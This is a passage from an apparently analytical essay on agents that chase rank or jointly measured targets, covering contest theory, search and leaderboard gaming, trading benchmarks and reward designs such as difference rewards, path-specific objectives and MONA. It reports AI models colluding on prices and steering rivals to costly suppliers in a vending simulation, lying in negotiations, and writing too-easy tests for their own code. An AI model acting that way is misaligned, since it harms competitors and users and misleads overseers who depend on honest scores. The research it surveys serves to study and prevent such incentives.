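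Suppose *e* units of effort cost e²/4 dollars, so the next unit costs about e/2. Each agent adds effort until the next unit costs $10, which happens at 20 units and a total cost of $100. Both do this, so each still wins half the time and expects to make $400, compared with $500 if neither had tried. But if only one agent stopped trying, it would win just 30% of the time and expect to make $300.

| Contest | Effort by each agent | Cost to each | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
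|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 20 | $100 | 50% | $400 |
| Prize of $2,000 | 40 | $400 | 50% | $600 |
| Luck between −25 and 25 | 40 | $400 | 50% | $100 |
| Each can also harm the other | 20, plus 20 of harm | $200 | 50% | $300 |

An agent rewarded for rank gains by harming its rival, because taking one unit off the rival's result improves its odds as much as adding one to its own. If harm also costs the same as work, each agent does 20 units of each, and both results end up where they would have been if neither agent had done anything. An agent paid $10 for each unit of its own result would also do 20 units of work, but it would gain nothing by harming anyone.

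With less luck, each unit of effort changes the odds more, so competitors spend more on effort. If luck ranged only from −20 to 20, the same calculation would give a cost of $625 for an expected prize of $500. Maloney (2003), in lecture notes on the model, points out that competitors take part only if the expected prize covers the cost of their effort, so this contest has no such resting point. A large lead reduces effort. If one agent in the original contest starts 80 units ahead, catching up costs the other more than it is worth, and both stop trying.

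Lazear and Rosen showed that, for workers who don't mind risk, prizes for rank can produce the same efficient effort as pay for output. The $100 that each agent spends is wasted only if nobody wants what the effort produces. Neither the ranking nor the loop gain measures whether anyone does. In this example, each agent's best effort stays at 20 when the other's changes a little, so the gain is zero and the efforts settle immediately.

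### Copying the page at the top

In web search, authors can see which pages rank highest and edit their own in response. Moshe Tennenholtz, Oren Kurland and their colleagues have studied this with ranking competitions, many of them between students. *CSP* (2025), which presents a simulator for such competitions, describes the design. The organiser gives every author a starting document. In each round, the authors edit their documents, a search engine ranks them for a query, and the authors see the ranking and each other's text before editing again. A series of rounds for one query is a game, and a competition consists of many games with different queries.

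Authors tend to copy whatever ranked highly in earlier rounds. This is sensible for each author, because they don't know the ranking formula and the winning document is the best available evidence of what it rewards. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports the same copying in competitions between people, between people and agents, and between agents alone. The documents grow more alike, so searchers have less variety to choose from. The paper also cites evidence that search engines built on language models favour text written by language models, which gives human authors a reason to use these models too.

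*Competitive Retrieval* (Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2024) studies a more realistic contest in which each document competes for several queries at once. The students still copied earlier winners, but in theory there may no longer be a set of documents that every author would leave unchanged.

For example, suppose two authors each divide six paragraphs among three queries. Whoever writes more paragraphs on a query ranks first for it, and each author wants to lead on at least two queries. If one author writes two paragraphs on each, the other can lead on two queries by writing three, three and none. The first author can then regain the lead on two by switching to none, four and two. Either author can always respond by giving up the query where the other has written most and writing at least one more paragraph than the other on each of the remaining two. The rewriting can continue indefinitely,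 although the number of first places stays at three.

Copying may make documents worse as well as more alike, depending on the agent's objective. Goren and Tennenholtz (2020), in *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, entered a program that replaced one passage at a time, choosing passages for their likely effect on rank and their quality. It did well against human authors on both. *RLRF* (2025) trained language-model authors on feedback from the ranking itself. It scored them partly on how far a document moved in the ranking as a fraction of how far it could have moved, so going from fourth to second counts as two-thirds. It found that language-model agents were good at gaining places but might be worse than people at staying faithful to the original document.

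Evidence from real websites is less direct. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) examined past versions of pages in ClueWeb09, a large collection of web pages, and found that very few pages would have stayed ranked first for more than a few periods. The changes resembled those in the student competitions, but it had no direct evidence that the people who wrote the pages were trying to rank for the queries it used.

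### Many entries on one leaderboard

A company can also gain places on a leaderboard by entering more often. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested several versions of a model anonymously on Arena and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, while academic labs tested none.

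Choosing the version with the highest score selects partly for luck, because each score depends on which users happened to vote. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, chance typically moves a score by about 6 points. A company that tests 27 equally good versions and keeps the highest scorer would publish a score about 13 points too high on average. A gap of 56 points corresponds to a 58% win rate.

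Singh and colleagues' simulations produced much larger gains, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the rough calculation above. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimated 32 to 56 points for 27 versions, but from only 4,676 matches in total, while a typical model on the live site has 3,464 votes of its own at launch.

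The operators are probably right about the size of the gain from luck, but even 11 points matter when the top 20 models are about 3 points apart on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052 with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores didn't show a real difference. That is correct, but it means luck alone put one copy several places above the other, which is why entering twice helps.

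The two sides disagree more fundamentally about real differences between versions. In a second test, two versions of a larger model finished 38 points apart, with nine models between them. LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps companies find the version that users prefer. This is reasonable as long as Arena's voters want what other users want. But Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference, and LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

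Singh and colleagues also trained models on varying amounts of Arena data. Raising its share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena's operators pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and has a language model judge the answers. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can train for this kind of test, but not how much anyone has gained on Arena by doing so. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since the operators run Arena and most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

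Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists several later rule changes. In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to frequent match-ups, which widened the margins of error and was supposed to produce more ties. But by March 2026, Hays and colleagues reported that Arena did not allow ties. In September 2025 Arena started removing votes from users with anomalous voting patterns and marking the scores of models tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrived.

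If the old votes still count, 3,000 new ones halve a 13-point error from a lucky start, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing a version that suits Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score and limit the number of versions, perhaps to three at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither change. Companies may still test multiple versions and receive the results privately.

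Publishing every score would not remove the incentive to enter copies, because the votes on each copy give the company another chance at first place. Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models in advance. If the scores from the votes don't match that order, the models that are out of order all receive the lowest score among them. Suppose a company enters two copies and ranks copy A above copy B. If A scores higher, it keeps its score, and if B scores higher, B drops to A's score. The company's best score is A's in both cases, so entering B doesn't improve it.

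An agent's rank can also depend on which other models take part. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) added ten copies of whichever model most helped a chosen competitor. The competitor usually gained one to seven places, and one model rose from 19th to 4th. Even without manipulation, luck helps the winner finish first, so its score is likely to be too high. According to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), halving this error takes about four times as many test questions.

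### Agents that know they are in a contest

A rank target should also change how an agent treats risk. Suppose a trading agent is $500 behind the leader with one trade left, and the leader has stopped trading. A safe trade earns $100. A gamble has a 30% chance of earning $600 and otherwise loses $400, so it loses $100 on average. An agent with a profit target makes the safe trade, but an agent whose target is first place takes the gamble, because the safe trade would still leave it $400 behind.

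There is very little evidence on whether language models behave this way when they know their rank. The closest test is Alpha Arena, a contest in which the company Nof1 gives models $10,000 each to trade. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a school science-fair paper by Lu and Wang, reports that in one mode of the late-2025 season, models saw their current rank and had first place as their goal. Lu and Wang left this mode out of their analysis, and no published study seems to isolate its effect.

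A difference between modes in one season would be weak evidence. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports that Nof1 itself warned that the contest's first season was short and sensitive to prompt wording. In a separate test on historical markets, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

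Business simulations provide more evidence about conduct, although they compare agents playing alongside others with agents playing alone, rather than informed agents with uninformed ones. In Vending-Bench Arena, a contest run by Andon Labs, each agent runs a vending machine at the same location and can email, trade with and pay its rivals. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a price-fixing cartel and directed competitors to expensive suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion, and that it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies.

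These actions suggest different goals. A cartel that raises everyone's profits does little for rank, so it fits the contest's official score, the final bank balance. A prize for first place would reward sending a rival to an expensive supplier, but doing so may also increase an agent's own profits by weakening a competitor. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that misconduct was more pronounced in the shared version than in solo runs. That comparison can't isolate the effect of competing for rank, because an agent on its own has nobody to collude with or mislead.

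Shared play can also change who wins. According to TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 led the solo leaderboard with an average balance of about $11,182 but finished second in a shared round on 24 July 2026 with about $7,000. *FM-Bench* (2026) found a similar difference in a simulated league where agents manage teams. In solo play, the four best runs each held the title continuously to the end. When 15 agents shared a league, ten different models won the title at least once, and the champion kept it in only 2 of 19 seasons.

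Whether misconduct helps an agent depends on the contest. In *PieArena* (2026), agents that lied more than their opponents in negotiations tended to get a larger share. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), where agents compete for karma points and can lose points through removals, the two agents with the most harmful strategies finished last of ten and had the least steady gains. Both were Gemma models, however, so they might have done badly with any strategy.

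### When rank is a reasonable target

Rank is useful when something outside the agents' control affects all of them. In Wang's test, exposure to the market and to common investment styles accounted for a median of 78% of the agents' returns. Comparing agents that traded in the same market at the same time removes much of this effect, but an agent that takes more market risk will still rank higher in a rally and lower in a crash.

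Rank is also easy to check. A user can often say which of two answers is better without being able to give either a meaningful score. An employer who pays by rank likewise needs to know only who did better. Lazear and Rosen found that workers who dislike risk sometimes prefer to be paid by rank.

A company choosing between two translation programs could reasonably use rank. It can give both programs the same new documents, hide their names from the judges, and allow one entry each. Neither program can affect the other's work, and the company wants better translations. If the judges prefer one program in 52 of 100 comparisons, the company should call it a tie, because two equally good programs would often be at least that far apart by chance.

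## Choosing an objective that other agents cannot move

A company comparing two translation programs can keep each one from affecting the other's score. Most of the agents in earlier sections share a market, an auction or an audience, so their owners need to change the objective instead. The six main replacement objectives deal with different influences on the measured quantity. In the opening example, program A's target depended on A's own sales, B's reactions, and C, which sold on a timer. The table shows how each replacement treats these three influences.

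| Replacement | A's own output | B's reactions | C's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the end result | Counts against A if it worsens the price | Can still change the price A gets | Can still change the price A gets |
| Use a figure fixed beforehand | No effect until the next update | No effect until the next update | No effect until the next update |
| Subtract the agent-made part | Removed | Removed as far as A's owner can identify it | Removed as far as A's owner can identify it |
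| Pay for the agent's own contribution | Kept on purpose | Depends on the calculation | Cancels out if the joint result is a simple sum |
| Compare with peers | Kept | Kept | Cancels out if it affects all peers equally |
| Train so that influence earns nothing | Still moves the number, but earns A nothing | Still move the number | Still moves the number |

### Measure the end result itself

A fund that tells a program to sell 9% of volume usually wants a good price, which it can measure directly by comparing the average price the program obtained with the market price when the order began. Traders call the difference *implementation shortfall*, a term André Perold introduced in 1988. In a teaching example by Hasbrouck (2018), a strategy would have made $2.00 a share at the prices used to plan it. In practice it buys at $22.10 and sells at $23.80, making $1.70, so the shortfall is 30 cents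 a share.

No agent can change the starting price once the order has begun. If the program sells too fast and pushes the price down, its score falls. Under the volume rule, the same sales would only have raised its target.

The most common benchmark for a trading order is the *volume-weighted average price*, or VWAP, the average price per share across all trades in the market while the order runs. In *Implementation Shortfall*, an article for the broker ITG, Mittal explains how a trader can beat this benchmark at the client's expense. Suppose a program has two hours to buy 200 shares of a stock that starts at $100. Every 100 shares it buys raise the price by $1, and other people trade 1,000 shares an hour.

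If the program buys 100 shares each hour, it pays $101 and then $102, for an average of $101.50, the same as the market's. If it buys 150 in the first hour at $101.50 and 50 in the second at $102, its average rises to about $101.63, but its early buying also raises the market's average to $101.74. The second schedule beats the benchmark by 11 cents even though it costs the owner 12.5 cents more per share. Measured against the starting price, the second schedule is worse.

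Measuring against the starting price also has a drawback, because the result mixes skill with luck. If bad news arrives halfway through a sale, even a well-run program will show a large shortfall. *Measures of Implicit Trading Costs and Buy-Sell Asymmetry* therefore argues that no single measure suits every purpose. It uses shortfall to measure what an investment strategy costs to carry out, and VWAP to measure how well a trader executed it. An owner who uses shortfall to judge a program needs many orders. If luck typically moves the result of one order by 1% and a bad rule costs 0.1%, averaging about 400 orders reduces the typical error to 0.05%, half the cost of the rule.

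This replacement also leaves a possible feedback loop through the price. A program that predicts further falls can protect its score by selling sooner, and if many programs do this, their sales cause the predicted fall. The replacement is best when the owner can measure what it wants, can average over many cases, and doesn't expect other programs to rush to sell. An advertiser might similarly use profit after advertising costs instead of return on spend, although rivals could still affect that profit.

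### Use a figure fixed beforehand

A program can follow the usual volume for each minute instead of the actual volume. If the market usually trades 20,000 contracts in a given minute, a 9% rule sells 1,800 in that minute, regardless of the actual volume that day. Busseti and Boyd (2015), in *Volume Weighted Average Price Optimal Execution*, describe this kind of schedule, fixed before trading starts, as standard among brokers.

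Updating the figure can bring the loop back slowly. Themis Trading, a broker, argues on its blog that as more traders follow the usual daily pattern of volume, the pattern becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose the four programs that each trade 30% of volume base their trades on the previous month's average instead. Their combined gain is still 1.2, so volume still grows without limit, but each round now lasts a month instead of a minute, which gives people time to notice. Leaving the programs' own trades out of the average would remove the loop.

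The main drawback is that the agent ignores new information during the day. Busseti and Boyd estimated part of this loss by simulating orders on real data from the New York Stock Exchange. A schedule that used live information typically missed the VWAP by 10% less than the fixed schedule did. This suggests that live volume data helps a little on most days. However, recorded volumes can't respond to simulated orders, so the test measures the benefit of live information but not the risk of a feedback loop.

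A fixed figure works well when the number follows a stable pattern and the owner can tolerate being wrong on an unusual day. It is a poor choice for something like demand for a new product, which has no reliable history.

### Subtract the agent-made part

The owner can also keep the live number but remove the agents' output before the program uses it. The owner can measure the program's own output exactly from its log, but needs account labels or an estimate for other agents' output. This option therefore suits exchanges and platforms better than individual funds.

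The correction doesn't have to be perfect to stop runaway growth. If a filter removes 80% of the four 30% programs' trading from the volume they follow, the gain falls from 1.2 to 0.24, and the filtered volume settles at about 1.3 times outside trading.

The filter can also err by removing genuine investors, which would make the program trade too slowly. Anyone who benefits from being counted has a reason to disguise automated activity, as Smith did with his streaming bots. The filter is worth maintaining when outside input changes a lot from day to day and somebody can label its sources reliably.

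### One minute under three rules

Suppose 100,000 contracts trade in a minute when 20,000 is usual, and half of them are resales between fast traders. The table compares the original 9% rule with the last two replacements. The final column shows how long a sale of 75,000 contracts would take at each rule's pace.

| What the program follows | Volume counted | Contracts sold that minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
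|---|---|---|---|
| Live volume | 100,000 | 9,000 | 8 minutes |
| Live volume minus resales | 50,000 | 4,500 | 17 minutes |
| Usual volume | 20,000 | 1,800 | 42 minutes |

The live rule clearly sells too fast, but the choice between the other two depends on the 30,000 extra contracts that are not resales. If they come from investors who want to buy after good news, selling only 1,800 a minute needlessly prolongs the sale. If they come from frightened owners selling to anyone who will buy, even 4,500 is too many. We can't tell these cases apart from volume, because every trade has a buyer and a seller. Subtracting the resales removes the feedback, but the remaining volume still doesn't measure demand.

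### Pay for the agent's own contribution

A company that runs several agents towards one result has another option, which is to reward each agent for what it adds. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the *difference reward* for this purpose. An agent's reward is the joint result minus what the joint result would have been without its contribution:

D = G(all agents) − G(all agents except this one)

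where G is the joint result. To calculate the second term, the company removes the agent's action or, as *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes it, replaces the action with a fixed default.

Suppose three agents produce 10, 20 and 70 units, but the company can use only 80 of the 100.

| Agent's output | Joint result with all agents | Joint result without this agent | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
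| 10 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 70 | 80 | 30 | 50 |

If the company instead divided the 80 in proportion to output, the smallest agent would get 8. It could raise its reward to about 14.5 by doubling its output to 20, although nobody could use the extra units. With a difference reward, doubling its output would earn it nothing.

The method works because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so when an agent changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as the joint result. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) explains that an agent therefore can't raise its reward with a change that lowers the joint result.

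The rewards in the table add up to 50, not 80, so they are unsuitable for dividing a budget. They also don't show which agents the company can do without. Stopping either of the smaller agents alone would not lower the joint result, but stopping both would cut it to 70. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that when agents interact, no set of fixed scores for individual agents can add up to the right value for every possible group.

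#### Evidence that it helps agents learn

An early test used a game in which 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to go out, and overcrowding made a night less valuable to the group. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* reports an average joint result of 13.05 in a typical run with a difference reward, compared with 6.01 when every agent received the whole joint result and 3.25 when the reward was divided evenly. The best outcome for the group put six agents on each of six nights and crowded the other 132 into the seventh, which a company whose agents represent different customers might not accept.

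Rewarding every agent for the joint result gives agents the right incentive, but each agent's reward also rises and falls with the others' luck. A difference reward can remove much of this noise. Ben-Gal and Tong tested it on teams of nine small language models answering school maths problems. A program picked one of the nine answers at random, and only that answer earned a reward. Copies trained with an estimated difference reward beat otherwise identical copies trained with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. In an earlier experiment with three agents, no method clearly did better. The agents in the nine-agent test didn't influence each other, so the test supports the claim about noise but doesn't show what happens in a feedback loop.

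Ben-Gal and Tong also show why rewarding only the winner differs from using a difference reward. Suppose a system uses one agent's answer 80% of the time and another's 20%, and both answers are correct. The system would still be correct without the first agent, so that agent's difference reward is 0. A rule that rewards whichever agent the system picks would still give it 0.8 on average. Similarly, a reward based on rank can reward an agent for displacing an equally good rival.

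#### What happens without the agent

The difficult part is working out what the joint result would have been without the agent. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), this requires rerunning the situation or modeling it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does this for teams of language models by removing one agent's contribution while keeping the other agents fixed, and notes that such methods take a lot of computation for long texts. *The Trace Is the State* points out that with language-model teams, we can also rerun everything that came afterwards, including later agents' responses.

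The two versions produce different results when agents react to each other. Once their sales settle, A and B each sell 1,000 shares a minute out of a total of 10,000. Removing A while keeping B's sales fixed cuts the total by 1,000. If B can react, it sells only 889, and the total falls by 1,111. The second calculation correctly credits A with the 111 shares a minute it caused B to sell.

Neither version helps if the total is worthless. If G is trading volume, an agent that trades 1,000 shares with itself raises G by 1,000 and gets the full reward. Ben-Gal and Tong prove the general point that subtracting any quantity that does not depend on the agent's own output leaves the average direction of training unchanged. A difference reward therefore trains agents towards the same joint goal as a shared reward, but with less noise. It is a good choice when the joint result is worth having and the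 company can simulate or rerun the system without each agent.

### Compare with peers exposed to the same shocks

Comparing an agent with real peers is often easier than comparing its world with a hypothetical one, as difference rewards do. Suppose sales rise by 10% during a warm spring in a city where an advertising program operates, and by 8% on average in four other cities with similar programs. The warm weather helped sales in all five cities, so the difference of 2 percentage points is a better estimate of what the program achieved than the full 10%.

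In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1981) showed that this kind of information is the only benefit of paying people relative to each other, and concluded that "Competition per se is worthless." If an owner can already measure the effect of the weather, comparing the cities adds nothing. Nalebuff and Stiglitz are more favourable to competition in *Prizes and incentives*. They found that relative pay adjusts automatically when conditions change for everyone, and is better than individual pay when those conditions are very uncertain.

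But subtracting the peers' average lets an agent improve its score by harming a peer, as it could under ranking. If an agent has four peers and makes one of them lose $100, their average falls by $25 and the agent's score rises by the same amount. With a hundred peers, the score would rise by only $1, so a large comparison group makes sabotage less worthwhile.

A comparison also can't detect a problem that affects every program. If all five programs bid up the price of the same advertisements, their profits fall together and none looks worse than before. The score may even reward a program for bidding slightly more than the rest.

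Scoring an agent against the average avoids one problem with scoring it by rank, because finishing first earns no extra reward. The trading agent that was $500 behind the leader would then do better to make the safe trade than to gamble.

Peers are hard to choose because programs in the same market, which face almost the same shocks, are also the most likely to affect each other. Programs in separate cities are less likely to do so, but they share fewer shocks. I would use this option only if the peers plainly can't affect each other's results, and I would also check the group's average against something outside the group.

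### Train so that influence earns nothing

The remaining option applies to agents that learn, which may discover that they can score better by moving the measure than by doing their job, like the simulated speculators that pushed up prices before selling. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an agent so that it gets no credit for this kind of influence.

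A *path-specific objective* starts from a *causal influence diagram*, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines as a causal network with added nodes for the agent's decisions and for the values that make up its score. The simplest version has four nodes: the agent's action, an ordinary part of the world, a delicate part of the world, and the reward. Arrows lead from the action to both parts of the world, and from both parts to the reward, so the action can affect the reward by two paths. The path-specific objective counts only the effect that travels through the ordinary part.

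Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. Their examples include people's political beliefs, the market price of an asset, and a performance measure that another agent uses.

Suppose a trader buys 100 shares at about $100 and pushes the price to $104. Ordinary training credits it with a gain of up to $400. If price is treated as the delicate part, training scores the purchase as if the price had followed its natural course and stayed at $100, so the gain is zero.

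Someone has to choose that natural course. The most principled way is to simulate what would have happened under a trusted default behaviour. A simpler way is to assume a rule for how the delicate part usually develops, and the crudest is to assume it stays at its current value.

#### What the first tests found

In one small test, an agent had to reach an ice cream before it melted. The long way earned 1 point and the short way earned 10, but a person was standing in the short way. An ordinary agent pushed the person into a river and took the short way. When the person's position was treated as the delicate part and frozen during training, the agent took the long way, but it still took the short way if the person fell in for some other reason. The method's main attraction here is that an agent can respond to a number without having a reason to move it.

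Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' preferences as the delicate part. The method slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted, because even random recommendations changed them in this simulation.

That result shows the method's main limit. It removes the incentive to influence something but does not prevent the influence, so it is safe only if accidental effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition *stability*. A and B do not meet it because they raise volume without ever having had an incentive to, so a path-specific objective would not change their loop.

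This method could even make a selling program worse. If training treats the price as unaffected by the program's sales, it doesn't penalize the program for pushing the price down. The designer also needs a reasonable causal diagram, which is hard to draw for a real market. When effects extend over several steps, experiments alone can't measure the influence along one path, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

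#### Later tests and related methods

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tried path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first, an agent that was usually strong could defend or retreat, and an opponent saw its choice before deciding whether to attack. With ordinary training, the agent learned to defend even when it was weak, so that it looked strong. When they cut the link from its choice to the opponent's decision during training, it learned to retreat when weak.

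In the second game, the agent could earn points only by giving another player information, so cutting the link left it with nothing to learn. Another method checked each strategy for deception before allowing it, and found the best honest strategy in both games. The games were small enough to check every possible situation, which would be much harder in a market.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that an assistant may have a reason to influence a person even if training judges it by how the person's preferences would have developed naturally. In one example, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his natural ambition would push him into that life. Judging the assistant this way also gives up any chance of improving on the natural course.

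A shorter planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either. It prevents plans that take many steps, but clickbait is rewarded on the next click, and only an agent that looks further ahead would count the loss of trust.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent over a short horizon. At each step, an overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, and training rewards the agent for that estimate without waiting for the actual outcome. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests it hadn't written.

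MONA can't stop an agent from gaining a high score with a single bad action, such as flattering the overseer. Because it also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, its developers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. When agents jointly produce a number, the overseer's estimate must not depend on the number's later values. If it does, the agent again has a reason to influence those values in advance.

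Path-specific objectives and MONA make the most sense when an agent might learn to manipulate the measure. If the agent follows a fixed rule, changing the formula is simpler.

### What a fixed target ignores

The main objection to avoiding jointly produced numbers is that they often contain useful information because many agents produce them. A market price reflects what thousands of traders know, and a program that ignores it may keep selling at yesterday's price after new information has come out.

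*Block Trade Contracting* (Baldauf, Frei and Mollner, 2024) supports this objection. It models a client who buys a large block of shares from a dealer, while the dealer buys the same number in the market. If the contract used only the starting price, the dealer would bear all the risk that the price changes later and would want payment for it. If it used only the closing price, the dealer could profit by pushing that price up.

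The best contract in the comparison averages the day's prices, with extra weight on the opening and closing ones. Early prices are attractive to the client because the dealer's buying raises later prices. But the dealer can gain by buying early and raising every later price that the client pays, and extra weight on the closing price reduces this incentive. In a rough calculation, the contract cost the client 9.8% less than a simple average over time and 40.1% less than the closing price alone.

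Live prices can therefore be worth using even though the dealer can influence them. *Principal Trading Arrangements* (Baldauf, Frei and Mollner, 2022) also found conditions under which a VWAP contract is best, and *Optimal contracts for delegated order execution* (Larsson, Muhle‐Karbe and Weber) found that a well-designed contract often comes close to the result the client would get without any conflict of interest. But these studies concern one client and one dealer, and don't test what happens when many dealers react to the same number. They therefore can't show that the information in live prices is worth the risk of a feedback loop.

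The loop gain gives a rough way to compare the two. Suppose news multiplies outside trading by *m*. A program that follows usual volume will then count too little by a factor of *m*. Once the loop has settled, a program that follows live volume will count too much by a factor of 1/(1 − gain). The live number is closer to the truth when

gain < 1 − 1/m

If news doubles outside trading, the threshold is 0.5. With a gain of 0.05, live volume is about 5% too high, so it is a better guide than the usual figure, which is half what it should be. With a gain of 0.8, the usual figure is better because live volume is five times what it should be. On a day without news, m is 1, so a correct fixed figure is never worse than live volume. The comparison treats trading at twice the right speed and at half the right speed as equally bad, so an owner who fears a crash more than a delay should set a lower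 threshold.

The answer also depends on what information the agent adds to the measured quantity. A program that only follows volume adds none, so other traders lose no information if it switches to a fixed figure. But arbitrageurs link markets by responding to live prices, so making them ignore those prices would break the link.

Sometimes the owner can get the news from a source the agents don't produce. A trading program could use one volume schedule for ordinary days and another for days with a central bank announcement, and a shop could adjust its advertising for the weather. This keeps some of the benefit of current information without feeding the agents' reactions back into the target. It won't help with surprises, so an agent that must respond to them may have to keep following the live number, within limits.

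## Limiting and testing a loop that has to stay

An owner who keeps a live target can still restrict how the agent responds to it. The owner can set most limits alone, but only the venue can stop everyone at once or change how it calculates a benchmark. Every limit has drawbacks, so it helps to test how strong the loop is before deciding how strict to be.

### Limits the owner can set

A price limit stops the agent from trading at worse than a set price. Beyond that price, the agent no longer reacts to the measured quantity and adds nothing to the loop gain. A limit 2% below the starting price would have stopped the selling program of May 2010 before the market reached its low. But the program would still have had at least 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts to sell, a serious problem if the price hadn't recovered. Programs with the same limit may also restart together when the price returns to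 it, so it is safer for a person to restart each one.

A gentler version slows the agent down as the price worsens. Interactive Brokers' *Price Variant Percentage of Volume* gives the example of an order to sell at a 10% rate when the price is $100. The rate rises or falls with the price, by 5 percentage points for each 1% change, but stays between 1% and 20%. At $99 the program sells at 5%, half its normal rate. The broker describes these rates as shares of average daily volume, but the same settings would work with live volume. A 1% fall in price would then halve the program's contribution to the loop's gain.

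A minimum duration caps the rate of output. If the 2010 program had been required to take at least two hours, it could have sold at most 625 contracts a minute. At normal market volume, it would have sold about 530 a minute, so the cap would have had no effect. Once market volume rose above about 6,900 contracts a minute, the program would have stopped responding to further increases, and its contribution to the loop's gain would have been zero. The drawback is that the owner is exposed to price changes for longer.

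A lower cap on share reduces the gain in proportion. Cutting a 9% rule to 4.5% halves the gain and makes the sale take about twice as long. A share cap protects less than a fixed ceiling, because the amount it allows still grows with volume. It also covers only one owner's agent. If the four programs from the earlier example each cut their share from 30% to 10%, the gain falls from 1.2 to 0.4, but six more programs with the same cap would raise it to 1. A broker that runs programs for several clients can cap their combined share.

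The owner can also make the agent respond more slowly, for example by moving only part of the way to its new target each round. If it moves a fraction *s* of the way and the original loop gain is *g*, each round multiplies a disturbance by

1 − s(1 − g)

The three mapping apps had a gain of −1.2, so the traffic swung more widely each round. If they move only halfway to the new value each round, the factor is 1 − 0.5 × 2.2, or −0.1, and the swings almost disappear after one round. With a gain of 1.2, moving halfway gives a factor of 1.1, so the number still grows. Slower responses can stop swings but not runaway growth, and they don't change the level at which a loop settles.

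Averaging has the same limitation. If the four 30% programs follow the average of the last ten minutes, volume eventually grows by about 3.5% a minute instead of 20%. It then doubles in about 20 minutes instead of four, which gives somebody time to step in. Both methods also slow the response to real news.

### Pauses and wider windows

A venue can pause trading, as the futures exchange did for five seconds in 2010. No agent can add to volume during a pause, so the gain is zero until trading resumes. The pause helps if new buyers arrive in that time; otherwise, the agents restart with the same rules and the same gain. A pause also blocks people who urgently need to trade, and may move the selling to another venue.

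Widening the window over which a venue or data company calculates a benchmark has a longer-lasting effect, because each trade then counts for less. The best evidence comes from the WM/R 4 p.m. rate, the main currency benchmark. Many funds need to trade at this rate because the indices they follow use it. Their banks trade while the rate is being set, and those trades help determine it.

Before 15 February 2015, the calculation used prices from one minute around 4 p.m. London time, and it now uses five minutes. The method takes up to one trade a second from each trading platform, finds the median price of the sales and of the purchases, and uses the midpoint between the two medians. If a bank's trades move the price for 12 seconds, they affect 20% of a one-minute window but 4% of a five-minute one.

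Evans, O'Neill and colleagues (2018), in *Fixing the Fix?*, studied the change for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, using records that identified each trading firm. They found three main effects:

- **Price reversals faded.** In most quarters from 2012 to 2014, prices that had moved into the window tended to move back afterwards. From 2015 this pattern was generally too weak to distinguish from chance.
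- **The rate became slightly harder to distort.** In a simulation with five outlying trades, the five-minute window halved the error. But the error was under one basis point (0.01%) even with the old window, because a few extreme prices barely change a median.
- **The rate became much harder to match.** The typical gap between the benchmark and the average price that traders got during the window rose from 1.22 to 7.07 basis points. On a $100 million trade, that is an increase from about $12,000 to $71,000, in either direction.

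The first effect is weak evidence that the wider window helped, since allegations of collusion between banks had also emerged in 2013, and the end of that collusion could explain the effect. Evans and colleagues don't try to separate the two causes. They also write in their summary that the rate became more representative of prices during the rest of the day, but they found no difference when they compared the three months before and after the window was widened.

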